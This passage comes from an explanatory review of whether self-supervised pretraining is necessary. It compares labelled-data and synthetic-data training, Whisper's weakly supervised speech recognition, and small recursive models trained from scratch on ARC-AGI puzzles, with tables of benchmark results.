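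Pretraining on labelled tasks alone gave about 80% of the usual gain on GLUE, 89% on SQuAD and 67% on SuperGLUE, where it scored six points below standard pretraining. There was no such gap on translation. The model pretrained on labels scored slightly higher than the standard one for French and Romanian, and for French even the model without pretraining matched the standard one. The paper suggests that translation benefits less from pretraining on English text. The French dataset is also very large, so pretraining had little to add.

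These results probably overstate the benefit of labelled pretraining, because the mixture included the target task, so the model had already trained on the labels later used for fine-tuning. The model without pretraining also trained for only a third as many steps in total. On the other hand, the standard model had enough web text never to repeat a passage, while the labelled mixture must have repeated its smaller datasets many times. A larger and more varied collection of labels might have closed more of the gap. All the scores come from ordinary validation data, so they measure how far labels can replace unlabelled text on familiar inputs, but not on out-of-distribution ones.

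### Translation pairs and new languages

A change of language is a severe shift for a text classifier, and translation pairs are labelled data directly relevant to it. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, trained an encoder called LASER on 223 million sentence pairs covering 93 languages. The encoder was a recurrent network that processed each sentence in both directions and compressed it into one vector of 1,024 numbers. A second network, the decoder, produced an English or Spanish translation from that vector alone.

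The encoder received no label for the input language. Sentences with the same meaning needed the same translation, so training pushed their vectors together, even across languages. Artetxe and Schwenk then discarded the decoder, froze the encoder, and trained a small classifier on English inference pairs. Its inputs were the premise vector p, the hypothesis vector h, their elementwise product and the absolute difference |p − h|. They tested the classifier on professional translations of inference pairs into 14 languages, without training it on any inference labels in those languages.

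The table compares its accuracy with that of a multilingual BERT fine-tuned on the same English task.

| Test language | LASER | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73.9 | 81.4 |
| Spanish | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| German | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| Arabic | 71.4 | 62.1 |
| Chinese | 71.4 | 63.8 |
| Urdu | 61.0 | 58.3 |

BERT scored 7.5 points higher than LASER in English but 9.3 points lower in Arabic. LASER therefore had greater effective robustness to a change of language, and its advantage in Arabic can't come from higher reference accuracy. The translation pairs seem to explain that advantage. After a translation system turned the Arabic test sentences into English, an English classifier built on BERT scored 70.4%, almost the same as LASER. Translation pairs also gave Orhan's German–French model a large gain on COGS.

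LASER's pretraining included all of these languages, so they were new only to the inference classifier. LASER also needed enough translation pairs to work well. In a separate test, the encoder had to match English sentences to their translations. Its error rate was 0.9% for German, which had 8.7 million training sentences, and 83.5% for Breton, which had 29,000. Multilingual BERT was an early model, so the comparison doesn't show how LASER would do against later multilingual pretraining.

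### Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

By 2022, most leading speech recognisers began with self-supervised pretraining on audio. A well-known example is wav2vec 2.0, which learns from recordings without transcripts before developers fine-tune it on transcribed speech. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) skipped the self-supervised stage and trained a transformer called Whisper from random weights on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. An earlier effort to combine existing high-quality datasets had reached only 5,140 hours.

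The transcripts were free but unreliable. The researchers removed many that probably came from other speech recognisers, whose output often lacked commas or was entirely in capitals. They also checked that each transcript was in the same language as its audio. Many errors remained, so they call training on these transcripts weak supervision.

The usual measure is word error rate:

WER = (substituted + missing + added words) / words in the correct transcript.

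Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Whisper was not trained on LibriSpeech's training set, yet both models had an error rate of 2.7% on its clean test recordings. Because the two error rates are equal, the comparison needs no fitted line to correct for differences in reference accuracy.

| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
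|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Wall Street Journal | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Common Voice | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| CORAAL (regional African American speech) | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| CHiME6 | 65.8 | 25.5 |
| Average of 13 test sets other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3 | 12.8 |

Self-supervised pretraining was not necessary for robust speech recognition, nor was it enough to make wav2vec 2.0 robust after fine-tuning on audiobooks. But comparing wav2vec 2.0 with Whisper doesn't isolate the effect of self-supervision, because their labelled data also differed. All of wav2vec 2.0's transcripts came from one kind of recording, while Whisper's came from many speakers, rooms and microphones. A model with both wav2vec 2.0's pretraining and Whisper's transcripts might do better than either. The test recordings may also have been less out-of-distribution for Whisper, because it was trained on so much audio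 from the web.

The amount of labelled audio mattered too. When Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized models on random fractions of the data, the average error rate on English was 30.5% with about 3,400 hours, 14.4% with 13,600 hours and 9.9% with the full set. The smallest set was large by academic standards, but the model trained on it made about as many errors as wav2vec 2.0 did on a similar group of tests.

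Labels for one language could only partly replace labels for another. Across languages, the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in transcribed audio, which corresponds to

WER ∝ hours^(−1/4).

On this trend, reducing the error rate for a language from 60% to 30% would take 16 times as much transcribed audio, and reducing it to 15% would take 256 times as much. Few of the world's languages have that much transcribed audio.

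Models with self-supervised pretraining also kept an advantage on some recordings. On VoxPopuli, a multilingual set of parliamentary speech, Whisper had an error rate of 13.6%, while XLS-R, a self-supervised model fine-tuned on that dataset, had 10.6%. Whisper did better on a multilingual version of LibriSpeech, with 7.3% against 10.9% for XLS-R. Radford and colleagues suspect that other models did better on VoxPopuli because their unlabelled pretraining audio included it and because it has more labelled data for fine-tuning. If so, unlabelled data from the same source as the test recordings can still help more than a much larger collection of labelled data from elsewhere.

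*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, concludes from Whisper that scale and diversity can substitute for carefully curated data and complex training objectives. Whisper's data-size experiment supports the claim about scale. The claim about diversity is plausible, but the Whisper researchers did not vary diversity separately.

### Learning to transcribe from 82 hours

Speech models trained from random weights fail badly when there is little labelled audio. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (November 2026), Zolkepli fine-tuned 24 multilingual speech models on 50 languages with little transcribed speech. The training set had at most 1,000 clips per language and 82 hours of audio in total. Zolkepli also trained several of the architectures from random weights on the same clips.

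The models were scored by character error rate, which is like word error rate but counts letters, averaged over the languages. Every randomly initialised model ended with an error rate 60 to 77 points higher than its pretrained counterpart's. After eight passes through the data, one of them still produced repetitive loops on 1,145 of the 1,250 test clips.

The comparison was not entirely even, because Zolkepli tuned the learning rate for each pretrained model but used one untuned rate for the randomly initialised ones. Most of the randomly initialised models did train for twice as many epochs. Zolkepli expects a better training recipe to close only a little of the gap, because 82 hours of audio is far too little to learn speech from scratch. That seems right, given that Whisper's training set was more than 8,000 times as large.

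The large gap measures the value of pretraining of either kind, not of self-supervision specifically, because a model pretrained on transcribed audio did about as well as one pretrained on unlabelled audio. w2v-BERT 2.0, pretrained on unlabelled audio in 143 languages, had a character error rate of 12.7% after fine-tuning. Whisper large-v3, pretrained on transcribed audio, reached 13.5%. On the 12 languages that no model's documentation lists, the two were 0.4 points apart, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

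Self-supervision may still have been more efficient here. Whisper large-v3 has more than twice as many parameters as w2v-BERT, and Whisper medium, which is closer in size, scored 14.8%. The two families also produce their output differently, so this small difference could have other causes.

For four of the languages, Zolkepli could test the fine-tuned models on recordings from a different source, with other speakers, texts and microphones. The median model kept 79% of the improvement it had gained on the original recordings. Most of what these models learned was therefore about the language rather than the original recordings. The test did not include the models trained from random weights.

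### Text classifiers from random weights

Some text tasks need much less labelled data. In *For Perception Tasks*, Balestriero and Huang (2024) trained language models with billions of parameters from random weights to detect sentiment, spam and toxicity. The models performed almost as well as pretrained models fine-tuned with LoRA, and occasionally better, sometimes with only a few thousand labelled examples.

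This is less surprising given that individual words are often enough to predict the label. A review that contains "dreadful" is usually negative, whatever its grammar. Krishna and colleagues likewise found that a small transformer trained from scratch came much closer to a pretrained one's performance when sorting news by topic than on MNLI, where the relation between two sentences matters. LoRA is also not always the strongest way to fine-tune a pretrained model, so the comparison may understate what pretraining can add.

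Balestriero and Huang's central claim is about accuracy on held-out examples, not on text from a new source. The film-review results of Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that equal accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of accuracy after a shift. A randomly initialised classifier that relies on the words in a few thousand labelled examples could easily fail on synonyms or slang missing from those examples.

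### Synthetic questions and answers

In 2026, two groups trained general-purpose language models from random weights on questions and answers instead of ordinary web text. People have not written enough questions and answers for this, so both groups generated them with existing language models.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, converted web pages into about a billion pairs of instructions and answers:

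1. A small model turned about 18 million real user queries into templates, such as a request to compare one thing with another.
2. A search system matched each web page with templates that the page could answer.
3. A version of Llama with 3 billion parameters filled in each template and assembled an answer, copying at least 80% of it from the page.
4. Another model rated the results, and the pipeline kept those with at least four points out of five.

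Models with 1.8 billion parameters were then trained on either these pairs or the original pages, with the same number of tokens. With a corpus of 300 billion tokens, the model trained on the pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a collection of questions from academic benchmarks, and the model trained on the pages scored 24.0%. A model trained on questions and answers generated by an existing method scored 27.1%.

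Much of this advantage may come from training on the test format. The standard model had no instruction tuning, while the other was trained only on instructions. Patel and colleagues argue that their data are closer to how people use language models. That is a good reason to train on them, but it also makes the benchmarks more familiar. They concede that a model with standard pretraining would probably predict ordinary text better. Neither result measures robustness to a new kind of input.

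*It's All Training* (2026) includes a test closer to a distribution shift. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text, mostly questions with reasoning and answers, based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH beat two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia text and on educational documents. It led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had received extra training on conversations and exam questions.

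The researchers then asked a larger SYNTH model to describe the subjects of 600 Wikipedia articles that were not among the sources. They broke its answers into single facts and calculated

precision = supported facts / (supported + contradicted facts).

On subjects from the source articles, the model declined to answer 20% of the time and had a precision of 82%. On the new subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and the precision of its remaining answers fell to 62%. OLMoE, which uses about as many parameters per token but had trained on trillions of tokens of web data, declined on 7% of the new subjects and kept a precision of 81%.

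The SYNTH model sensibly declined to answer questions on unfamiliar subjects, having learned to do so from training questions that called for a refusal or a correction. But it could not supply the missing facts, and no training method could have produced them from those articles. The web-trained model did better because its corpus covered more subjects. For factual questions, a better format does not easily make up for narrow coverage.

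Both projects also depended indirectly on self-supervised pretraining, because they used pretrained models to generate data. One used versions of Llama to write instructions, and the other used fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma, guided by examples from a larger model, to write questions. This is normal practice, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes how developers moved from prompting large language models for new text to having smaller ones rephrase web pages. A network trained on the generated data can skip self-supervised pretraining on web text only because an earlier network went through it.

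### When a label is a long text

The distinction between labels and unlabelled text blurs when the labels are sentences or whole documents. An MNLI label is one of three categories, so it carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and the labels of all 393,000 training pairs would fit in 80 kilobytes. A single 20-token translation, with a vocabulary of 32,000, can carry up to about 300 bits. The true amount is much smaller because many words are predictable, but a model trained to translate learns to predict them, as a language model does in pretraining. This may be another reason labels were as good as web text for T5's translation tasks but not for SuperGLUE.

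Supervised training on written answers is also close to language modelling in form. The model learns to predict each token of the answer from the input and the answer tokens before it. It does not have to predict the input itself, and the grammar experiments by Ahuja and colleagues showed that this difference is important.

By this standard, LASER and Whisper are supervised, because LASER's loss leaves out the source sentence and Whisper's leaves out the audio. *FineInstructions* is harder to classify. Its answers are formatted as labels, but at least four-fifths of each answer is text from a web page, so the model still spends most of its training learning to continue human-written documents. SYNTH is even closer to ordinary pretraining, since it uses next-token prediction and differs mainly in the content of its text.

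Whisper also learned some language modelling from its transcripts. Radford and colleagues call its decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and they often gave it the preceding part of the transcript as context for resolving unclear speech. During development, the models began to insert plausible but almost always incorrect names for the people speaking. Many of the training transcripts named the speaker, so the models had learned to predict a name even when the audio contained no clue to it. The researchers fixed this by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without speaker names.

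## Small reasoning models trained without pretraining

Whisper needed a huge amount of transcribed audio to work without self-supervised pretraining. Since 2025, several groups have reported surprisingly good results with far fewer labels. Their networks, which have 76,000 to 27 million parameters and start from random weights, learn to solve visual puzzles from about a thousand examples or, in one case, from a single puzzle.

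### ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system learns a new skill from a few examples. Each puzzle has two or three demonstration pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns every input grid into its output grid. The solver then has two attempts to get every cell of the output right for a new input.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes a puzzle called "Color the Boxes", in which light blue lines divide each input grid into nine boxes. In the output, the middle box is magenta and the corners are black. The side boxes are red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left. The solver has to work out that a box's colour depends on its position relative to the others.

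These puzzles contain no text, but they are relevant to whether pretraining is necessary because each one has its own rule. A model has to combine familiar ideas, such as symmetry, counting and objects, in a new way instead of just matching a test puzzle to one from the training set. SCAN and COGS similarly require new combinations of words. When a network starts from random weights, researchers also know everything it has trained on, so they can more easily rule out prior exposure. But the puzzles don't test how a model handles slang, a new topic or missing facts.

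The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 training puzzles and 400 public evaluation puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has 120 public evaluation puzzles, which are harder and often combine several rules.

### One network, applied many times

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that ordinary transformers have too few layers for problems that require many sequential steps. Their model, HRM, reuses the same layers instead of adding more. It has 27 million parameters in two modules, one of which updates its state several times for each update of the other. After each pass, the training algorithm compares the model's answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights. The next pass continues from the state the model has reached. This method is called deep supervision.

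Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network of about 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It works with the question x, a draft answer y and a set of working notes z, all stored as vectors:

1. The network f updates the notes six times: z ← f(x + y + z).
2. It uses the notes to update the draft: y ← f(y + z).
3. It goes through both steps three times, and the training algorithm computes the gradient only for the third.
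4. The algorithm compares the draft with the correct answer and adjusts the weights. The network then starts again from its current draft and notes, up to 16 times.

The data pass through the equivalent of 42 layers between corrections. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with two attempts allowed on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
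| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

The Sudoku and maze results are impressive for 1,000 training puzzles each, but the test puzzles came from the same source, so the scores measure learning from few labels, not robustness to a shift. The results also depend heavily on the architecture, as they did for transformers trained from scratch on COGS. Removing attention gave the best Sudoku score and the worst maze score. Doubling the layers to four, with about the same computation, lowered Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit such small datasets.

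The training data was much larger than the original set of about a thousand examples. The researchers made 1,000 variants of each Sudoku by reshuffling it in ways that keep it valid, and 1,000 variants of each ARC-AGI puzzle by swapping colours and rotating, flipping or shifting the grids. They could do this because they knew which changes leave a puzzle's rule essentially intact. Few such changes exist for ordinary text, since swapping the words in a review usually changes its meaning. The closest equivalent for language is Lake and Baroni's method of shuffling word meanings to create practice exercises.

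### Training on a single puzzle

Liao and Gu's CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and trains new weights for each puzzle on that puzzle alone. It relies on the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the shortest program that reproduces them. A program that contained the puzzle's rule could be much shorter than one that listed the colour of every cell, which would take about 3.3 bits per cell because there are ten colours.

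CompressARC approximates the search for a short program by training a network to turn random numbers z into the whole puzzle, including the missing output. It minimises

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids).

The first term is the number of bits of information stored in z, which is zero if z is pure noise. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions for the known grids. A cell needs one bit if the network gives its true colour a probability of 50%, and about 0.01 bits at 99%. The loss doesn't include the missing output, so the network fills it in using what it has learned from the rest of the puzzle. The loss also leaves out the bits needed to store the 76,000 weights, so it is only a rough measure of the program's length.

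On "Color the Boxes", the network reproduced the light blue lines after 50 training steps and had the right colours in the side boxes after 350. Liao and Gu then found that z stored the positions of the lines and a table linking directions to colours. They call this a lucky run because in some repeats the network lost part of this information, and in those it usually failed.

CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, using 2,000 steps and about 20 minutes per puzzle. A standard image network trained only on the target puzzle's demonstration pairs solved 0.75%. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC solved about 4%, according to ARC Prize, which runs a competition on these puzzles.

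CompressARC had no pretraining, but Liao and Gu built a lot of knowledge into the network. Rotating a grid or swapping its colours changes the network's output in the same way, and special operations shift patterns by one cell or extend them in a straight line. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to guide this design, which may be one reason CompressARC solved more of those puzzles (34.75%) than of others. They also cite a program with no neural network that reached 40% on a private set by searching through rules. For grids with simple rules, human design can evidently replace some of what a model would otherwise learn from data.

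### What the recursive models learn from the test puzzles

HRM and TRM learn from a puzzle's demonstrations during training, rather than working out a new rule from demonstrations in their input. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual procedure. Each demonstration pair, including those from the evaluation puzzles, becomes a separate training example, while the test outputs stay hidden. The model also learns an identifying vector for each puzzle. When the model receives a test input, this vector is its only link to that puzzle's demonstrations.

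Solving a new puzzle therefore requires training the model again. This is a form of test-time training, which the competition allows, and it doesn't reveal the answers. But it makes the test less out-of-distribution than it appears, because the training set already contains labelled examples of every rule in the test.

Most of HRM's performance seems to come from these examples. Liao and Gu report that HRM scored 31% when trained only on the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations, compared with 40.3% when the training puzzles were included. In further tests from ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, summarised in *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize also found that HRM's two-module design mattered little. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the design raised accuracy only from 35.7% to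 39.0% compared with an ordinary single-pass model, while deep supervision raised it from 19% to 39%.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much three parts of the procedure contribute to TRM's score, using a public copy of TRM that scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1.

- **Voting.** TRM normally solves 1,000 variants of each puzzle and submits the most common answers. With a single pass over the original puzzle, accuracy fell from 40.00% to 29.25%.
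- **Puzzle identity.** With a blank or random identity, accuracy fell to zero.
- **Recursion.** Accuracy was already 38.25% after the first recursion step and rose only to 40.50% by the fourth.

The fall to zero shows that TRM can't infer the rule from the test input alone. This is less surprising than it sounds, because without the right identity the model has no way to know which rule to apply. Later recursion steps add only a small gain, but recursion may still be useful because correcting the model repeatedly during training may be what makes its first step so accurate. These results come from one trained copy of the model and may not hold for others.

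The identities also make TRM larger than its reported 7 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau gave every variant of every puzzle its own vector of 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 variants of each, these vectors contain as many as 490 million numbers.

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that a puzzle's identity may select a stored program, which the small network runs. If the network could also run programs for new puzzles, learning new identities should be enough to solve them. McGovern (2025) tested this in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* by freezing a TRM trained on ARC-AGI-1 and learning only identities for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The score was close to zero, so the network itself had to change.

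Earlier training on other puzzles was still useful. McGovern trained a TRM on 1,280 public puzzles, then fine-tuned all its weights on the demonstrations from hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It solved 6.67% of the hidden puzzles after 12,500 fine-tuning steps, whereas training a TRM from scratch normally takes about 750,000 steps. In language-model terms, the training on public puzzles is supervised pretraining, and here it mainly saved computation.

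### When recursion helps with unfamiliar inputs

*Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a model, URM, that also applies shared layers repeatedly and adds an operation that mixes neighbouring tokens. URM scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 with one attempt per puzzle. In a comparison with equal computation, a simpler recursive model scored 40.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and the best ordinary transformer scored 23.75%.

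Shakhvalieva and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they compared HRM, TRM and URM with a non-recurrent control and their own 13.6-million-parameter recursive model. They also added two tasks with explicit out-of-distribution tests. In Arithmetic, the model has to restore missing operators, such as plus and then times in (3 ? 5) ? 2 = 16. The familiar test has results up to 101, as in training, and the shifted test has results from 102 to 201. In Game of Life, the model has to predict how a pattern of live and dead cells will look after a certain number of steps. The shifted tests use new starting patterns or more steps than in training.

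The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right, with two attempts on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model | Arithmetic, familiar | Arithmetic, shifted | Life, familiar | Life, shifted | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recurrent control | 78.5 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 33.5 | 1.7 |
| HRM | 92.0 | 13.8 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 40.3 | 4.2 |
| TRM | 98.8 | 36.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 44.6 | 2.5 |
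| URM | 95.6 | 28.5 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 53.3 | 7.5 |
| New recursive model | 96.3 | 71.2 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 59.5 | 11.7 |

The non-recurrent control was competitive on ARC-AGI-1, where it was only 1.25 points behind HRM with one attempt instead of two. All five models did poorly on ARC-AGI-2. Recursion helped most on the shifted Arithmetic test, where the new model scored almost ten times as high as the control. But recursion alone was not enough on Game of Life, where HRM and TRM did no better than the control.

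On Arithmetic, the new model was slightly less accurate than TRM on familiar problems but twice as accurate on shifted ones. When different recursion steps received gradients, the new architecture scored 99.6% on familiar problems but only 17.9% on shifted ones. None of these models was pretrained, so the training procedure alone can make a large difference to robustness.

The 71.2% is probably too high, because the researchers compared eight such choices on the shifted test itself and trained each only once. The baseline scores are also uncertain. Shakhvalieva and colleagues report retraining HRM and TRM, but both models' two-attempt scores on ARC-AGI-1 match the originally published ones to the decimal. They also report a one-attempt score of 5.8% for URM on ARC-AGI-2, far below the 16.0% that Gao and colleagues reported, though the two groups used different numbers of layers.

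### Searching for a program

Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, tested new combinations more directly by generating puzzles from known operations. The training set had 14 kinds of puzzle, such as flipping a grid or shifting its contents one column to the right. The seven kinds in the test set used the same operations in new ways, such as flipping a grid left to right and then shifting its contents to the right.

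GridCoder 2 writes a program instead of drawing the answer. A small transformer, trained from scratch, proposes one instruction at a time and receives the result of running it before proposing the next. The system searches through the most probable programs for up to three minutes, until one produces the known outputs. GridCoder 2 solved 80% of the test puzzles, but only 10% without the search.

Ouellette compared it with test-time fine-tuning, in which a language model trains on the 14 kinds of puzzle, then on each test puzzle's demonstrations, and predicts the output grid directly. All the versions in the table use the Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct architecture.

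| Starting weights | Rotated and flipped training puzzles | Fine-tuning on the test puzzle | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Limited | Yes | 10% |
| Random | All | Yes | 36% |
| Pretrained | All | No | 50% |
| Pretrained | All | Yes | 90% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in their starting weights, so they give one of the cleanest comparisons between pretraining and training from scratch on new combinations. Pretraining raised the score by 54 points. Ouellette suspects that the pretrained model had already encountered similar operations, such as shifting the elements of a matrix. The rotated and flipped puzzles also made some test puzzles familiar. For instance, flipping a shift to the right turns it into a shift to the left, which was one of the kinds of puzzle in the test.

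Pretrained weights are not enough without a suitable training procedure. Roye-Azar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles, without adding puzzle variants or using test-time training, and it solved only about 2% of the evaluation puzzles.

GridCoder 2 came within ten points of the best pretrained version without any pretraining. It could check its programs against known outputs, while the fine-tuned models could not check their predictions this way. However, Ouellette had given it a programming language containing the operations it needed. An extended version of this language could express solutions to at most 18 puzzles in the real ARC-AGI-2 training set. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of those, or 1.5% of the whole set.

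### Pretrained frontier models

In 2025 the recursive models outscored several much larger pretrained ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists TRM at 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 37.0% and 4.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a system built on the pretrained model Grok 4 had already reached 79.6% and 29.4%.

The small models' advantage over standard pretrained models did not last. The highest ARC-AGI-2 score among the small models covered here that were trained from scratch is URM's 16.0%. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

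Differences other than self-supervised pretraining could also contribute to this gap. Frontier models are much larger, receive further training after pretraining, and can reason at length before they answer. They may also have trained on public ARC-AGI puzzles or similar ones, and the small models' scores mostly come from public evaluation sets rather than hidden ones. Still, the most accurate systems on these puzzles are pretrained, and the small models score far below them.

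The newest version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is even less suited to the recursive models' usual training because it replaces demonstration pairs with interactive environments, in which a system has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

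### Recursive models for language

Work on applying these designs to language is at an early stage. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a language-modelling study by Han that found a gap between a model with two update speeds and a plain recursive transformer. The paper cites it alongside evidence that extra sets of notes made TRM worse at Sudoku, which suggests that the two-speed model also did worse. *Mela* (2026) adapts the recursion of HRM and TRM for a memory system that keeps updating while the model is in use, and restores a hierarchy to address concerns about how well TRM scales.

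A recursive model trained to predict words in ordinary text has had self-supervised pretraining, so its success could not show that pretraining is unnecessary. A better test would train a recursive model from random weights on the labels of a task such as MNLI, then compare it with a pretrained model on HANS.
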